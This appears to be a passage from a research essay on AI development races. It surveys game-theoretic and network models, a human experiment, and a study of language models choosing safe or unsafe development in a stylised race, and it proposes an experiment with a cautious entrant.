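
Anyone assessing the entrant's effect on other labs' safety would also have to estimate when those labs would have found the same methods themselves. If a rival was six months from the same discovery, the entrant's paper made that rival safer for only those six months. That could still matter a lot if the rival went through a dangerous stage of development during that time. The entrant's founders might also have done the same research at their old lab if they had stayed, in which case the new lab gets credit only for what it did better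 or published more freely.

Adoption alone wouldn't show that a rival had become safer. The rival may be as dangerous as before if it then releases a more powerful model sooner or cuts its own safety team. The most useful study would therefore track a rival's release dates, testing times and safety staff before and after it adopted a method, and compare them with those of labs that had not yet adopted it.

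## How people and AI models behave in race games

Most of the models described so far assume that each lab works out its best choice and expects its rivals to do the same. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well. Researchers have since tested how people and language models play a version of this game.

### Players who copy success

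In the basic game, two developers race to finish *W* steps of work and win a prize, *B*. In each round, a developer can be safe, which costs a little and moves it one step, or unsafe, which moves it *s* steps. Each round also brings in income, which the two share in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer may have a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is *p* if it is always unsafe and half of *p* if it is unsafe half the time.

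Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a population of 100, developers sometimes compare their earnings with another's, and they are more likely to copy its strategy the better it has done. A strategy that beats its rivals can therefore spread even if everyone is worse off once they have all adopted it.

When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, the conditions are simple. Two safe developers share the prize after *W* rounds. Two unsafe ones share it *s* times as fast, if they avoid a setback. Developers as a group therefore do better with safe play when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

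*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

For safe play to spread, *p* must be higher. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against the first and nothing against the second. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against the first and half against the second, which is three times as much in total, and gets it *s* times as fast. Safe play therefore has the advantage only when

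*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With an *s* of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though every developer would earn more if all were safe. Below 33%, it also spreads, but the developers gain from it. Developers that start safe and then copy their rivals don't change the thresholds, because one safe round at the start is enough to lose the race to a rival that is always unsafe.

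More competitors make the problem worse. With *N* developers in each race, the lower threshold stays the same and the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. At the same speed, this upper threshold rises from 78% with two developers to 88% with three and 94% with five. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, which then beats all the safe ones.

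In another version of the model, a setback wipes out the safe rivals' earnings too. In short races, this leaves both thresholds unchanged, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. In the terms of the 2013 model, enmity is close to 1. In very long races, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and safe play spreads more easily, sometimes even where developers would earn more by taking risks.

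### Unequal connections

In that model, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on a network where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. The results hardly change if every developer has four neighbours, but if a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few, unsafe play is much less common in short races where it does harm.

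The hubs matter because they take part in more races and so can earn more in total, which leads their neighbours to copy them. Most of the improvement disappears when each developer's earnings are divided by its number of neighbours.

Cimpeanu and colleagues make some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race with a 50% risk, converting the best-connected developers sharply reduces unsafe play, and converting less connected ones after that adds little. In very long races, making only the best-connected of 1,000 developers permanently safe is usually enough to make everyone safe. But when everyone is connected to everyone else, making 10% of developers permanently safe has very little effect on the rest.

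The leading AI labs are probably closer to that last case, since there are only a few of them and they all compete with and watch one another. A new lab also starts with few connections. These simulations convert existing developers instead of adding new ones, so they are better evidence about persuading a leading lab to change than about founding another.

### People in a two-company race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran a version of the game with people and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. About 44% were from South Africa, and the average age was 28. Each person played a company racing against one randomly chosen opponent.

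A safe choice moved a company one step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk. Each round paid a small amount in experimental units:

| Player's choice | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
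| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which meant losing all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner that had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance under the 60% cap.

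If both players were always safe, each could expect 59 units. If both were always unsafe, each could expect 61 under the lowest cap, 27 under the middle one and 7 under the highest, so both would do better under the two higher caps if both were always safe. But a player could easily exploit an always-safe rival. In a nine-round race with a 60% cap, a player that was unsafe just once against such a rival would win by half a step and could expect about 103 units.

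From the second round on, people chose unsafe development more than half the time under every cap:

| Cap on the risk of a setback | Players analysed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. The difference was only 0.03 of a standard deviation, in the direction opposite to their prediction. They added the 10% cap later, and people were less safe under it than under either of the other caps, by about a third of a standard deviation. They had also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

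The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses done after these predictions failed. The strongest is that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. In a regression without interaction terms, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high in that case. For someone with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development, that would mean a rise to about 70%.

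The size of this effect is uncertain. In a second regression, which was part of the original plan and gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rise by only about a third when both players are level and the player's own last choice was safe. This result narrowly misses statistical significance. Still, because the pairs were random, the link between partners' choices is hard to explain unless at least one partner was reacting to the other or both drifted the same way as the race went on.

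The evidence that people take more risks when they are behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In its fullest regression, the effect of position depends on what both players did in the previous round. The coefficients imply these changes in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step that a player is ahead:

| Previous round | Change in odds per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
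| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

Players who were behind were clearly more inclined to be unsafe only after a round in which both players had been safe. That result is borderline (*p* = 0.048) and is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice (*p* = 0.11). A regression in which position always has the same effect shows no clear effect of position.

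The rules also gave trailing players a reason to be unsafe that real labs would not have. An unsafe choice always paid 1.4 units more in that round, and it carried a risk only if the player went on to win or tie. A player too far behind to catch up could therefore collect the extra units without risk. Some of the people who made unsafe choices while behind may have been doing this rather than trying desperately to win.

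### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reported how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the same two-company game. Several of these are small, cheap models rather than their makers' best. The authors compared 60 records of play from each model with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, the shares of unsafe choices were:

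| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models | 73% to 83% |

A model's average can be close to the human one even when the model plays differently from people. People showed all 11 of the common patterns of play identified in the records, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three patterns, all mostly safe, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records matched no common pattern, although its average was almost the same as people's.

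A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the gap between the companies best predicted what GPT-5-nano did. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap. The three Gemini models also became safer as the cap rose, but were still unsafe more than half the time under the highest cap.

For comparison, Pham and colleagues give predictions from a copying model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for this version of the game. With strong copying, the model predicts 99% unsafe play under the 10% cap, 98% under the 60% cap and 2% under the 90% cap. People's behaviour varied far less across the caps. To match it, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players copy success only weakly and often switch strategy at random.

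The AI models behave very differently depending on how the prompt describes them. When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble was almost uncorrelated with unsafe play.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. A detailed test of understanding used a different and fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models may do much better, but that test did not include them.

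### Adding companies

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played the version with three to five companies. Each played ten races for every combination of cap and group size, with copies of the same model as its rivals. The shares of unsafe choices were:

| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less safe as companies were added. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe much less often in the two-company game, between 50% and 58% of the time depending on the cap. The study has no matched two-company races, so this difference could come from changes in the prompt or the payoffs rather than from the number of companies.

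The payoffs change because all the companies share one fixed market. If every company is safe, each earns 1 unit a round with two companies, 0.33 with three and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. So adding a company makes safety less profitable as well as adding a rival. This can happen in real markets, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of lower profits from the effect of more rivals.

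With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. Under prompts that described a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, with leaders unsafe 63% of the time and companies in last place 50%. Unsafe choices move a company forward, so according to the paper, the leaders may be the companies that were already taking more risks. The human experiment has the same problem because each player's position also depended on earlier choices.

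### What these experiments can test

The human experiment gives moderate evidence that rivals respond to one another's choices, which matters for whether other labs would slow down if one did. It is weaker evidence on the theoretical results about gaps between labs, because Fernández Domingos and Han did not assign positions at random. Kassab and Xie (2025) did so in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, by varying the starting positions in a laboratory patent race.

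The larger limitation is that neither experiment includes a catastrophe as most race models define it. A setback hurts only the player that took the risk. Players therefore cannot protect anyone else by being careful, and they have no reason to fear a reckless winner, the fear behind the Saviour Trap.

The stakes are also tiny. People may be more careful with a company or their lives than with £2, or they may compete harder when the prize is control over a powerful technology. Lab leaders can negotiate, hire one another's staff and ask governments for rules, while these players could only choose between two buttons. The number of players never changes during a race, so the experiments cannot show how existing competitors react when a new one arrives.

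### An experiment with a cautious entrant

Researchers could test the effect of a cautious entrant directly by letting two people race for three rounds and then assigning each pair at random to one of three conditions:

| Condition | What happens after round three |
|---|---|
| No entrant | The two players continue alone |
| Ordinary entrant | A third person joins and can choose freely |
| Bound entrant | A computer player joins and is always safe |

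Comparing the first two conditions would show what an extra competitor does, and comparing the last two would show how much the entrant's caution matters. Comparing the first and third matters most to someone deciding whether to found a cautious lab, because it would show whether the entrant makes the race safer.

A catastrophe would have to wipe out every player's earnings, which it does not do in the existing game. Its probability could depend only on the winner's unsafe choices in one version and on everyone's in another. Researchers would record both the probability of catastrophe and how often the original two players were unsafe, since those two could become more reckless while the overall race became safer. They should also keep the income from each round the same when a third player joins, so that a more crowded market does not distort the result.

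The entrant's starting position also needs to vary, with some entrants starting well ahead, some level and some behind. A rival that always chooses the unsafe option gains half a step per round on a safe entrant, or three steps over six more rounds, so an entrant that starts level could win only if both of the others showed a lot of restraint. Players in some groups should know that the entrant is bound to be safe, while those in other groups should have to work this out from its choices.

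This kind of design has precedents in public goods games, in which each person decides how much to put into a fund that benefits the whole group. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* used computer players that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. Its participants did not know that some of their neighbours were computers, which many experimental economists would consider unacceptable. Telling everyone at the start that some players may be automated would avoid that problem.

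Consistent contributors seem to influence others in public goods games. In *Ripples in the pond*, a small study with 108 participants, groups that included one averaged 6.5 for cooperation, compared with 5.6 for groups without one. *When cooperation begets cooperation*, a review, describes earlier work by Weber and Murnighan in which consistent contributors led others to give more, and more often. Races differ in that a safe player is easier to beat, whereas a generous player in a public goods game makes the whole group richer. In a three-way race, a person who sees one safe rival and one unsafe rival may also copy the unsafe one because it is the greater threat.

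A fourth condition could help test whether a real lab would stay cautious under competition by adding a person who is free to choose but loses twice as much as the others in a catastrophe. A computer player that can't cut corners could not test this, because its caution is fixed. If the person became as unsafe as an ordinary entrant, that would support the view that a cautious lab ends up racing like the others.

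The experiment would need many more people than the one in July. It would take roughly 140 groups per condition, or nearly a thousand people for the first three conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a third of a standard deviation. That is about the size of the difference between the 10% cap and the others. Testing several starting positions separately would require more people. Teesside University, where Han works, describes a project of experiments on AI races, covering penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements. Researchers could add an entrant to the same kind of game.
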